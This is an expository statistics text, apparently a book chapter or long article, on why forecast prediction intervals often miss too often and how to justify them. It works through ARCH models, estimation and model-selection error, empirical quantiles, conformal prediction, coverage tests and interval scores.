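Engle's example shows how errors can pass the usual checks and still give poor prediction intervals. He fitted a regression for quarterly UK inflation to data from 1958 to 1977. The residuals were white noise by conventional standards, since a test for autocorrelation up to lag 6 gave a statistic of 4.53, well below the critical value of 12.6, and only the ninth autocorrelation was more than two standard errors from zero.

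Engle's test on the squared residuals was not significant with one lag. With four lags, the statistic was 15.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.4%. Testing more than one lag length raises the risk of a false alarm, but the four-lag result would remain significant if its p-value were doubled to allow for two tests.

Engle then fitted a model in which the variance depends on the last four squared errors. The estimated standard deviation of the next error ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The ordinary regression had a single standard deviation of about 0.94 points, which gives a 95% range of ±1.85 points. If the errors were normal with Engle's average variance for the last four years of the 1960s, that range would cover 99.6% of them. With the average variance from 1974 onwards, it would cover only 78%.

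Five residuals were more than two standard deviations from zero, and all five occurred between early 1974 and mid-1976. Counting them would not have revealed the problem, because about 3.5 were expected. When Engle divided each residual by its own estimated standard deviation, three were beyond two standard deviations, and they were much more spread out over time.

The new model also changed the point forecasts. The coefficient on the previous quarter's inflation fell from 0.33 to 0.16 because the new fit gave less weight to volatile quarters. In a later study of the same example, Wallis emphasises that instability in the economy makes it hard to forecast both inflation and the uncertainty around it.

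### An influenza model with uncorrelated residuals

*A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu, 2025) fits a seasonal ARIMA model (an ARMA model for the changes in a series) to 168 monthly counts of US influenza A cases and applies three tests to its residuals.

| Test | What it checks | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
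| Ljung-Box | Autocorrelation | 13.4 | 0.34 |
| Lilliefors | Normality | 0.239 | below 0.001 |
| Goldfeld-Quandt | Constant variance | 5.35 | below 0.001 |

They conclude from the Ljung-Box result that the residuals are independent white noise. The test can't establish independence, and the p-value is somewhat too high because it matches 12 degrees of freedom, with nothing subtracted for the model's four coefficients. Subtracting four gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is still above the 5% level.

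The Goldfeld-Quandt test usually splits a record at a point in time and divides the variance of the later errors by that of the earlier ones. A ratio of 5.35 means the later errors had 2.3 times the standard deviation. If the two periods were equally long and the errors were normal within each, a 95% range based on a single σ would cover nearly all of the errors in the first half but only 87% in the second. The 87% matters more to a forecaster at the end of the record, who needs a range that suits recent conditions.

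That ratio may not reflect a lasting change. The record ends in December 2022, during an exceptionally large outbreak, and a few huge residuals from those months could account for much of it. The test's p-value also assumes normal errors, but the Lilliefors test clearly rejects normality, with D at 0.239 against a 5% limit of about 0.069 for 168 errors.

A difference between the two halves can't explain such a large D, because mixing two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by a factor of 2.3 produces a gap of only about 0.04. More likely, the errors are small in quiet months and very large in outbreaks. Monthly counts ranged from 12 to 151,234, with a median of 1,544. The model's published goodness-of-fit score implies a residual standard deviation of roughly 12,000 cases, so the textbook interval would be about ±23,000. For a forecast of 1,500 cases, it would run from about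 −21,500 to 24,500. The same interval could be far too narrow during a large outbreak.

The two rejections were a reason to change the prediction interval, for example by modelling the logarithm of cases. Non-normal errors with a changing variance don't show that the point forecasts are poor or that another method would give better ones. Agyemang and colleagues nevertheless took the rejections as a reason to look for a better forecasting model and turned to neural networks. They report much smaller errors for the networks, but those errors are on data rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, while the ARIMA errors are in cases. On Theil's U, an accuracy measure that doesn't depend on the units and is lower for better forecasts, the ARIMA model scored 0.466, almost the same as the 0.469 for the Transformer, the best network by squared error.

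### When the errors are independent

Zero mean, zero autocorrelation and a known constant variance justify the textbook interval if the errors are jointly normal, because uncorrelated errors are then independent. Engle notes that the values of an ARCH process are not jointly normal, although each is normal given the past.

A prediction interval doesn't require normal errors if the errors are independent and identically distributed. The next error's conditional quantiles are then the same as the overall ones, so the forecaster can estimate them from past errors. For the centred exponential errors, a long record would give a range close to the correct one of −0.97 to 2.69. The errors need not be symmetric or average zero, because their quantiles already reflect any skew or bias.

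But a forecaster can't establish independence by testing the errors and their squares for autocorrelation. In the first of the earlier coin games, each error is the current score plus the product of the previous two scores. Neither the errors nor their squares are autocorrelated. Mahdi proposes tests that also include correlations between errors and earlier or later squared errors, but in this game those are all zero too. The dependence appears only in more complicated combinations, such as the product of three consecutive errors, which averages 1 instead of 0.

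In this game, the overall quantiles still give a safe interval. The errors are −2, 0 or +2, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the 95% range is −2 to +2 and contains every outcome. But a forecaster who has worked out the previous two scores can rule out either −2 or +2 as the next error, and so needs an interval only half as wide.

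## Why do intervals miss too often on new data?

In practice, fewer than 95% of future outcomes usually fall inside a model's 95% prediction intervals, even when its residuals pass every test. Passing means that the residuals average zero, neither they nor their squares are autocorrelated, and their distribution looks normal. The forecaster then multiplies the residuals' standard deviation by 1.96 to get the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval.

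Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2002), in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, tested a family of exponential smoothing models on data from the M-competition and M3-competition. Nominal 95% intervals covered only between 71% and 87% of outcomes in data held back from fitting, according to a 2014 blog post by Hyndman (titled *Prediction intervals too narrow* on R-bloggers). If the new errors were normal, their standard deviation must have been about 1.3 to 1.85 times the one in the formula. As in Gardner's study of the M-competition, the shape of the error distribution alone can't easily explain coverage this low.

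Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast from a time series model: the random error term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the data will continue. Most intervals allow only for the random error. Chatfield gives similar reasons why intervals are too narrow, and adds errors that aren't normal and explanatory variables that the forecaster must also forecast. Residual tests mainly check the random error. They can also expose a model that misses an obvious pattern, but they can't show how far the estimates are from the truth or what will happen next.

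### Estimating the parameters

The effect of estimation is easiest to see when the forecast is an average. Suppose outcomes are independent with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the forecaster predicts the next one with the average of the last n, ȳ. The forecast error is

y_(n+1) − ȳ = (y_(n+1) − μ) − (ȳ − μ).

The first bracket is the random variation in the next outcome, with variance σ². The second is the mistake in estimating μ, with variance σ²/n. The next outcome played no part in the average, so the two are independent and their variances add up:

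standard deviation of the forecast error = σ√(1 + 1/n).

Residuals, by contrast, have a variance of only σ²(1 − 1/n), because each past outcome helped to determine ȳ and so lies, on average, a little closer to it than to μ.

The table shows the coverage of a nominal 95% interval, ȳ ± 1.96 standard deviations, for normal outcomes. In the last column, the forecaster also estimates σ from the same n outcomes, dividing by n − 1.

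| n | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Coverage, σ known | Coverage, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.049σ | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| 25 | 1.020σ | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 1.010σ | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 1.005σ | 94.9% | 94.6% |

With 50 observations, having to estimate the model's parameters lowers the interval's coverage by less than one percentage point. Chatfield therefore considers this a minor problem in most cases, but warns that it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the horizon is long.

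Each estimated parameter adds error to the forecast. In a regression with p coefficients and n observations, estimation raises the variance of the forecast error by about p/n times the noise variance σ², and lowers the average squared residual by about the same amount. With 8 coefficients and 40 observations, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of about √(1.2/0.8), or 1.22, times the root mean squared residual. Software usually corrects for the small residuals by dividing their sum of squares by n − p, but many time series programs leave out the variance that estimating the coefficients adds to the forecast error.

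The horizon matters because a small mistake can accumulate. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, in which each value is the previous one plus a constant c and a random disturbance. If the forecaster estimates c from n past changes, the estimate has a variance of σ²/n. A forecast h steps ahead adds the estimate h times, so the mistake contributes h²σ²/n to the variance:

variance of the h-step error = hσ² × (1 + h/n).

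Hyndman simulated 50 values with σ = 4 and forecast 40 steps ahead. Estimating the drift from the 49 changes between those values multiplies the forecast variance at the last step by 1.82. With σ known, the 95% interval at that step should be about ±67, but a formula that treats the drift as known gives ±50, which covers only 85% of outcomes. Of two functions in the same R package, one allowed for the uncertain drift and the other ignored it.

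Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the effect in a richer model. They simulated series with a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and fitted the same kind of model that had produced the data. The disturbances were independent and normal, so only estimation error could make the intervals miss too often. With 72 quarters of data, intervals that ignored estimation error achieved on average 92% of their nominal coverage. With 36 quarters they achieved 83%, and with 16 quarters 68%. Over all three lengths, the nominal 95% intervals contained about 76% of outcomes. In a second set of simulations, making a fifth of the disturbances more variable than the rest hardly changed the results.

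Some very bad cases pull these averages down. With 36 quarters, for example, the median was 89% of nominal coverage, while the average was 83%. In the quarterly series, the shortfall also grew with the horizon, from 12% one quarter ahead to 22% eight quarters ahead, but the monthly series showed no such increase.

### Choosing the model

Several models may pass the residual tests on the same data and still give different forecasts. Chatfield finds it illogical to search through many models, and so admit to not knowing the right one, but then compute intervals as if the chosen model were certainly true.

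Searching for explanatory variables also makes the residuals too small. Suppose a forecaster has 50 independent outcomes with variance σ² and 20 candidate variables that are pure noise, and keeps the one with the strongest correlation. By chance, that variable typically explains about 9% of the variance in the sample, so the residuals have a variance of about 0.91σ². On new data it explains nothing, and its spurious coefficient raises the variance of the errors by about 0.09σ², to 1.09σ². A nominal 95% interval based on the residuals would cover about 93% of new outcomes, even though the residuals would show no sign of a problem.

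Real searches are often more elaborate. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation by Adams, who tried 114 strategies for building a regression on data in which the outcome was unrelated to every predictor. The p-value for the regression's overall fit should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged less than 0.01 with every strategy that used one of two standard variable-selection methods.

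Prediction intervals from time series models can also miss too often when the model is chosen from the data. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) simulates 10,000 series of 100 values from an ARIMA model with one autoregressive term, one difference and one moving average term. It fits two models to the first 90 values of each series and forecasts the last 10. The model with the correct number of terms and differences had coverage only just below the nominal 80% and 95%. Coverage was noticeably lower for the model with these numbers chosen from the data, and it fell further as the horizon grew. The post suggests that a wrong number of differences may reduce coverage the most, because it changes the long-run path of the forecast.

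More flexible models can fit the past more closely, which widens the gap between their errors on the training data and their errors on new data. Chatfield describes fitting various neural networks, with Faraway, to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. The one-step errors on the test data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the training data. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which forecast worse despite fitting the training data better. If the errors were normal, doubling their standard deviation would cut the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to 67%.

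One series can't establish a general ratio between fitting errors and later forecast errors, and there may not be one. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, compared the two and found the differences "quite large and somewhat variable". Widening every interval by the same factor would therefore leave some too narrow and make others too wide.

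### From one step to many steps

Most residuals are one-step errors, but a firm may need an interval for sales a year ahead. Calculating that interval from one-step errors requires a model, because the error of an h-step forecast depends on how long each surprise keeps affecting later values.

In a random walk, every disturbance shifts all later values by its full amount. An h-step error is the sum of h disturbances, so its variance is hσ² and its standard deviation grows with √h. Under the model behind exponential smoothing with weight w, only a fraction w of each disturbance carries over to later values, which gives the earlier variance formula, (1 + (h − 1)w²)σ². In a first-order autoregression, the effect of a disturbance fades over time, so the error's standard deviation levels off as h grows.

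The effect of a disturbance can also grow over time. Suppose the changes in a series are autocorrelated, with each change equal to half the previous one plus a new disturbance. A disturbance of 1 then raises the series by 1 immediately, by 1.5 after one step, and eventually by 2.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error at each horizon for these processes when they all have the same independent one-step errors with a standard deviation of 1.

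| Process | 1 step | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, w = 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Exponential smoothing, w = 0.5 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.94 |
| Random walk | 1 | 2 | 3.46 |
| Random walk with autocorrelated changes | 1 | 3.13 | 6.43 |

A forecaster could not distinguish these five processes with any test of the one-step errors, but the correct 12-step interval is about six times as wide for the last process as for the first. Applying the √h rule to the series with w = 0.1 would make the 12-step interval more than three times as wide as it should be. For the random walk with autocorrelated changes, the same rule would make the interval 46% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval would cover only 71% of outcomes.

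### Forecasts that depend on other forecasts

A regression's residuals come from periods when the forecaster knew the explanatory variables, but for a future period the forecaster often has to predict those variables too. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that intervals from regression and other causal models are especially likely to be too narrow.

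Suppose the bakery finds that each extra degree of temperature reduces weekly sales by 2 loaves, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 6 loaves. If the errors in its temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, they cause errors in the sales forecasts with a standard deviation of 8 loaves. The total standard deviation is √(6² + 8²), or 10 loaves, if the two kinds of error are independent. If the errors are also normally distributed, a 95% interval based only on the residuals would cover 76% of outcomes.

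Draper's example of oil prices shows how large this kind of uncertainty can be. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios for supply, demand, growth and other inputs, and treated one scenario as the plausible middle case. Under that scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel. Draper derives a 90% range of $27 to $51 from the spread of the models, but the actual price was about $13.

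That range already reflected disagreement between models, which most prediction intervals leave out. But the models shared the same assumptions about the inputs, so their agreement was weak evidence that the forecast was right. One of the other eleven scenarios was close to what happened. The group had warned readers not to treat the middle case as its forecast, but it also concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

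Chatfield adds that none of the models' own intervals for 1990 contained the actual price. According to Draper's analysis, only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given a particular model, which is usually the only part analysts count. The square root of 0.2 is 0.45, so an interval based on that part alone would be less than half as wide as it should be. Even if the errors were normal and the interval were centred correctly, it would cover only 62% of outcomes instead of 95%.

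### When the process changes

A process may also change after the forecaster has fitted the model, and no test of the residuals can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. If the mean of the errors shifts by one standard deviation, a previously correct 95% interval covers 83% of outcomes, and if it shifts by two, the interval covers 48%. Chatfield cites the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as events that suddenly changed many economic series, and notes that such turning points are notoriously hard to predict.

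Slower changes can have the same effect over long horizons. *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 2001) cites M-competition results for Holt's method, exponential smoothing with a trend. Six years ahead, 33.1% of outcomes fell above the 95% interval and 8.8% below it. The overall miss rate is hard to interpret because the researchers apparently used a faulty formula to widen the intervals with the horizon, but a faulty width doesn't explain why almost four times as many outcomes fell above the interval as below it.

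Armstrong and Collopy then tested whether knowledge of the subject could predict the direction of such errors. They applied Holt's method to the logarithms of 44 annual series and noted when its trend contradicted the direction expected from the nature of the series, such as a falling forecast for a product in a growing market. In these cases, 81% of the 671 errors were in the expected direction, rising from 69% one year ahead to 89% six years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlapped and they came from only 20 series, so this is weaker evidence than 671 independent errors would be. Over all the series, the errors showed no tendency in either direction. They could therefore have passed a test of zero mean even though a forecaster with some knowledge of the subject could see that particular intervals were in the wrong place.

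### Nine processes and one average

These problems also affect the newest forecasting methods. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared classical methods with Google's TimesFM-3, a neural network trained on more than a trillion data points that forecasts new series without being fitted to them. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes and forecast the next 12 values of each from a history of 24, 48, 96 or 200 values. TimesFM-3 doesn't produce quantiles beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they compared 80% intervals.

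Averaged over the nine processes, TimesFM-3's intervals covered between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at every length. The classical intervals covered too few outcomes with 24 values but at least 80% with 96 or more. The results for single processes are much less reassuring than these averages. The table shows coverage over all four lengths for TimesFM-3 and for programs that automatically choose an ARIMA or exponential smoothing model.

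| Process | ARIMA | Exponential smoothing | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order autoregression | 77.7% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Autoregression with a moving average term | 76.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| ARIMA with drift | 70.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 75.6% | 66.1% | 84.6% |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and seasons | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Sudden jump in the level | 98.6% | 98.7% | 85.9% |
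| Growth that levels off | 83.3% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Occasional demand, mostly zeros | 83.6% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Autoregression with clustered large errors | 76.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Average | 79.4% | 79.0% | 81.4% |

The ARIMA program's average coverage of 79.4% is close to the 80% target only because high coverage on the series with a jump offset low coverage on the others. Without the series with a jump, the average is 77.0%. Coverage was below 80% for all four processes that belong to the ARIMA family and have constant variance, where the program had only to choose the terms and estimate the coefficients. The exponential smoothing program covered 68.6% of outcomes from an exponential smoothing process. With only 24 values, it never chose a seasonal model for these seasonal series.

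TimesFM-3's 80% intervals also missed too often in some cases, with coverage ranging from 58.3% to 92.1% across the 36 combinations of process and length. On average, its coverage was 4.7 percentage points away from 80%, compared with 6.6 for the ARIMA program and 10.1 for exponential smoothing. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that no method gave reliable 80% intervals for all nine processes.

The jump shifted the level by ten standard deviations of the noise, 70% of the way through the data available to the methods. The classical methods treated it as ordinary variation, which inflated their estimate of σ and made their intervals very wide. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide. A jump after the forecast would have had the opposite effect, but Ebrahim and colleagues left that case out because no method could have predicted it.

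Non-normal errors reduced overall coverage surprisingly little. The ARIMA program's intervals covered 76.0% of outcomes for the autoregression with clustered large errors and 77.7% for the one with normal errors and constant variance, a difference within the simulation's margin of error. But overall coverage doesn't show whether the misses were concentrated in volatile periods. It can also look right when the forecast distribution has the wrong shape. In the series of occasional demand, about 70% of the values were zero. The classical intervals covered slightly more than 80% of outcomes, but they came from normal distributions that gave some probability to negative demand. On a score based on all the quantiles from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the classical methods did worse than the plain quantiles of each series' past values.

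In a second simulation with forecasts up to 48 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's average coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24, and the ARIMA program's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

On real data, the 80% intervals missed too often in one test and too rarely in another. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, they covered 76.1% of outcomes for TimesFM-3 and 77.9% for the ARIMA program. On 101 monthly economic series, with forecasts from January 2025 to June 2026, they covered 83.8% and 91.3%, respectively. For these forecasts, the models used data from 2005 to 2024, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Those shocks may have widened the later intervals in the same way as the simulated jump.

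## How can a prediction interval be justified instead?

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by building the interval from the method's errors on data not used to fit it. These errors already reflect random variation, mistakes in the parameter estimates and flaws in the model. For a forecast four weeks ahead, the forecaster adds a low and a high quantile of past four-week errors to the new forecast, and so doesn't need a formula to convert one-week errors into four-week ones.

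### Quantiles of past errors

Williams and Goodman proposed this approach in 1971. As Chatfield describes it, they fitted a model to the first part of a series and forecast the values that followed. Then they added one observation to the first part, refitted the model, and repeated the process. The results were promising on monthly numbers of business telephone lines. The errors roughly followed a gamma distribution, which is skewed, but the quantiles allowed for that automatically. Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since, though computing power is no longer much of an obstacle.

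The quantiles can be chosen by ranking the errors. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 errors, so it falls below the r-th smallest of the n past errors with probability r/(n + 1). With 199 past errors, the 5th smallest and the 195th smallest give a 95% range, because the next error has a 5/200 chance of falling below the 5th and the same chance of exceeding the 195th. A 95% range needs at least 39 past errors. With exactly 39, its ends are the smallest and largest errors, so one extreme error can determine its width.

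Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, prove that the quantiles approach the right values in long records under two main conditions. First, the data must be stationary and ergodic, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same over time and long-run averages settle at their expected values. Second, the forecaster must always fit the model to the same number of recent observations. With a growing sample like Williams and Goodman's, older errors contain more estimation error than the next one will. But the difference can be small. If the forecast is an average of past outcomes, using 100 outcomes instead of 10 lowers the error variance only from 1.10σ² to 1.01σ².

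The proof doesn't require the errors to pass the usual tests. The quantiles reflect any bias or skew. The errors can be autocorrelated, although the forecaster then needs a longer record. The forecasting model can be wrong, and the method also works for forecasts based on judgment.

Lee and Scholtes tested 80% intervals on 1,000 simulated series of 120 values for each of several processes. They made each forecast from the latest 30 values, which left 90 one-step errors and 81 ten-step errors per series. The table compares the coverage of the quantile intervals with that of the standard normal formula. The true process is an autoregression with coefficient 0.85, except in the fourth row.

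| Forecasts | Formula, 1 step | Quantiles, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Quantiles, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, normal disturbances | 78.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Correct model, exponential disturbances | 89.1% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| Random walk model | 79.6% | 78.2% | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Autoregression for a true random walk | 78.3% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Correct model plus a bias of one standard deviation | 59.5% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 74.1% |

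One step ahead, the quantile intervals' coverage stayed close to 78% in every case, while the formula's ranged from 59.5% to 89.1%. Ten steps ahead, the quantile intervals' coverage was only 71% to 76%. Neighbouring ten-step errors share most of their disturbances, so 81 of them contain much less information than 81 independent errors would. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead, but these results suggest that accurate coverage at the longest horizons requires more.

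The intervals also have the right coverage only on average. They weight every past error equally, so their width hardly changes between calm and volatile periods.

### The Federal Reserve's ranges

Central banks use a simpler version of this approach. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, explain how the US Federal Reserve measures the uncertainty of its policy committee's forecasts. They took the errors of six public and private forecasters from 1996 to 2015 and averaged the forecasters' root mean squared errors (RMSEs) for each variable and horizon. The Fed's range is the committee's median forecast plus or minus this average. It should contain about 70% of outcomes, since 68% of normal errors lie within one standard deviation of zero.

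The ranges are wide. At the longest horizons, the RMSE for unemployment is about 2 percentage points, so a forecast of 5% comes with a range of 3% to 7%. Using six forecasters adds less information than it might seem to, because the correlations between their errors are typically 0.85 to 0.98.

Reifschneider and Tulip tested the coverage by counting how many past errors fell within one RMSE of zero. They couldn't use a test that assumes independent errors, because the errors are correlated over time and across forecasters. Instead, in an appendix to *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, they simulated 10,000 artificial histories with normal disturbances and the same estimated correlations, and compared the actual share of errors within that range with the simulated shares. At almost all horizons, the actual share did not differ significantly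 from 68%, although they concede that the test probably has little power.

The test can detect an unusually shaped error distribution, but it can't show that the range is wide enough for future errors, because the RMSE is calculated from the same errors that are being tested. If every error had been twice as large, the RMSE would have doubled too, and the same share would have fallen within the range. RMSEs for growth and unemployment rose substantially after the 2008 financial crisis, so a range based on the 20 years before it would have been much narrower than one that includes later errors.

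Reifschneider and Tulip centre the range on the forecast, even though past errors for many variables did not average zero. They argue that much of this bias reflects rare events in a short record, and that forecasters should learn from their mistakes. Their argument is weakest for short-term interest rates, which forecasters had overpredicted since the mid-1980s. Past bias raises the RMSE, so it widens the range on both sides instead of shifting it.

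The Reserve Bank of Australia uses quantiles of past errors. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that with 20 past errors, sorted by value, the 4th and 17th give a 70% range. That range contains 14 of the 20 past errors, but by the ranking argument it would contain the next error with probability 13/21, or 62%. The range from the 3rd to the 18th would contain it with probability 15/21, or 71%.

### Resampling errors through a model

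Past errors at a long horizon may be too few or too unreliable to base an interval on. Chatfield notes that their standard deviation may not increase steadily with the horizon, and suggests smoothing it across neighbouring horizons. Another option, called resampling or bootstrapping, uses only one-step errors and simulates possible futures by running random draws from those errors through a model.

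At the end of week 6, for example, the bakery forecasts 104 loaves for week 7. To simulate one possible future, it draws two of its past errors at random, say +6 and −4.

1. Sales in week 7 are 104 + 6 = 110.
2. The forecast for week 8 becomes the average of 104 and 110, which is 107.
3. Sales in week 8 are 107 − 4 = 103.

The bakery repeats this 10,000 times and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the simulated week 8 sales as its prediction interval. Six past errors would be far too few in practice, but with a longer record the interval would reflect any skewness or heavy tails in the errors.

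This method assumes more than the quantile method does. Drawing errors at random treats them as independent, so it breaks up any clusters of large errors. The method also assumes that the model carries each error forward correctly. If the errors are residuals, the simulated futures will usually vary too little. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which bootstrapped intervals were "far too narrow", and complains that practitioners tend not to report such failures.

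### Modelling the variance

None of these methods makes the interval wider just after a large error. To do that, the forecaster can model the variance. The most common choice is GARCH. If s_t² is the variance of the error e_t given the past, then

s_t² = ω + a·e_(t−1)² + b·s_(t−1)².

Suppose ω = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, which gives a long-run variance of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the current variance is 1 and the error is 4, the next variance is 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.5. With normal draws, the 95% interval widens from ±1.96 to ±3.10. The effect on the forecast variance then shrinks by a tenth at each step.

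The forecaster can take the interval's multipliers from past errors instead of the normal curve. This means dividing each past error by its own estimated standard deviation, finding the quantiles of these standardised errors and multiplying them by the current standard deviation. The method gives the right coverage at each point in time if the variance model is correct and the standardised errors are independent and identically distributed. Autocorrelation in the squared standardised errors, which the earlier tests can detect, would show that the model has missed some of the changes in variance.

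### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends the ranking argument to any forecasting model. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, a forecaster who wants a 90% interval takes four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data and then leave it unchanged.
2. Forecast 99 outcomes from the other part and record the absolute value of each error.
3. Sort these 99 values and call the 90th smallest q.
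4. Give the next outcome a range of forecast ± q.

The next outcome falls inside the range if its absolute error is among the 90 smallest of all 100. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the next absolute error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The outcome therefore has exactly a 90% probability of falling inside the range. This holds for any continuous error distribution and any model, though a poor model produces a large q.

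The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the forecaster might have had. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, the coverage for one set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The misses may also fall mostly on one side, since the range extends equally far above and below the forecast.

Errors in a time series are often not exchangeable. If large errors cluster, ten large errors in a row are more likely than the same ten scattered over the record. The order of the errors then carries information, which sorting discards. A lasting change is a bigger problem. If the 99 errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, q is about 1.64. If the standard deviation then doubles, the 90% interval will cover only about 59% of outcomes.

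### Adjusting after hits and misses

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the interval as outcomes arrive. Let α be the intended miss rate, here 10%. The forecaster chooses each interval as if the intended rate were α_t, and updates that rate after each outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The constant γ sets the speed of adjustment. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use γ = 0.005. With that value, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, so the next interval uses a higher quantile of the past errors and is usually wider. A hit raises the rate to 10.05%, which usually narrows the interval. One miss offsets nine hits.

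Adding up the updates over T periods gives

observed miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it reaches 0, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so the rate rises again. Once it reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and long-run coverage approaches 90% however the errors behave, even if they aren't exchangeable.

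The guarantee is weak over short periods. If γ is 0.005 and the working rate starts at 10%, the observed miss rate could be as high as 30% over the first 100 forecasts and 12% over the first 1,000. Over the first 10,000, it must lie between about 8.2% and 10.2%. A larger γ tightens these limits but makes the intervals jumpier.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular day. A forecaster who gave an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would achieve 90% coverage, but the intervals would be useless.

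### Counting the misses

A forecaster can test any of these intervals directly by comparing them with later outcomes. If x of n intervals miss and the intended miss rate is α, the likelihood-ratio statistic for coverage is

LR = 2 × [x·ln((x/n)/α) + (n − x)·ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − α))].

It measures how much better the observed miss rate explains the results than the intended one does. Suppose 10 of 100 nominal 95% intervals miss. Then

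LR = 2 × [10·ln(0.10/0.05) + 90·ln(0.90/0.95)] ≈ 4.1.

The test rejects the claim of 95% coverage because the statistic exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With nine misses, the test would not reject the claim. If the intervals miss 10% of the time, twice as often as intended, the test detects this in only about 55% of samples of 100.

The coverage test ignores when the misses occur. Christoffersen's test adds a check for clustering by comparing the miss rate just after a miss with the miss rate just after a hit. Suppose that, in the example, four of the ten misses came directly after another miss, and that the first and last intervals were hits. The miss rate was then 4/10 after a miss and 6/89 after a hit. A second likelihood-ratio statistic compares these two rates with a single rate of 10/99:

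LR = 2 × [4·ln(0.400/0.101) + 6·ln(0.600/0.899) + 6·ln(0.067/0.101) + 83·ln(0.933/0.899)] ≈ 7.4.

This also exceeds 3.84, so the misses are clustered. The statistic for the joint test of coverage and clustering is the sum of the two, about 11.5, which exceeds 5.99, the critical value for two degrees of freedom.

The clustering test compares only consecutive intervals, so it can fail to detect dependence between intervals further apart. It also suits only one-step forecasts. Misses at longer horizons can cluster even when the intervals are correct, because errors from overlapping forecasts share disturbances.

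Lee and Scholtes report this joint test for one-month-ahead forecasts of nine inflation-adjusted exchange rates. Their nominal 80% quantile intervals covered between 76% and 84% of outcomes, and no p-value was below 5%. However, the published p-values are those the coverage test alone would give, so they don't show whether the misses clustered.

### Scoring width and misses together

An interval can have the right coverage and still be wider than necessary. An interval score adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width. If the interval runs from L to U and the intended miss rate is α, the score is

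(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. If the bakery gives a range of 80 to 120 loaves and sells 110, the score is the width of the range, 40. If it sells 125, which is 5 above the range, the score is 40 + 40 × 5 = 240.

With the factor 2/α, reporting the correct quantiles gives the lowest average score. Raising the upper end by one loaf adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 40 whenever sales are at least one loaf above that end. These effects balance when the chance of sales exceeding the upper end is 1/40, or 2.5%, as a 95% interval requires. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, the correct interval has an average score of about 47. Sales would almost never fall outside Chebyshev's interval, but its width alone would give it a score of about 89.

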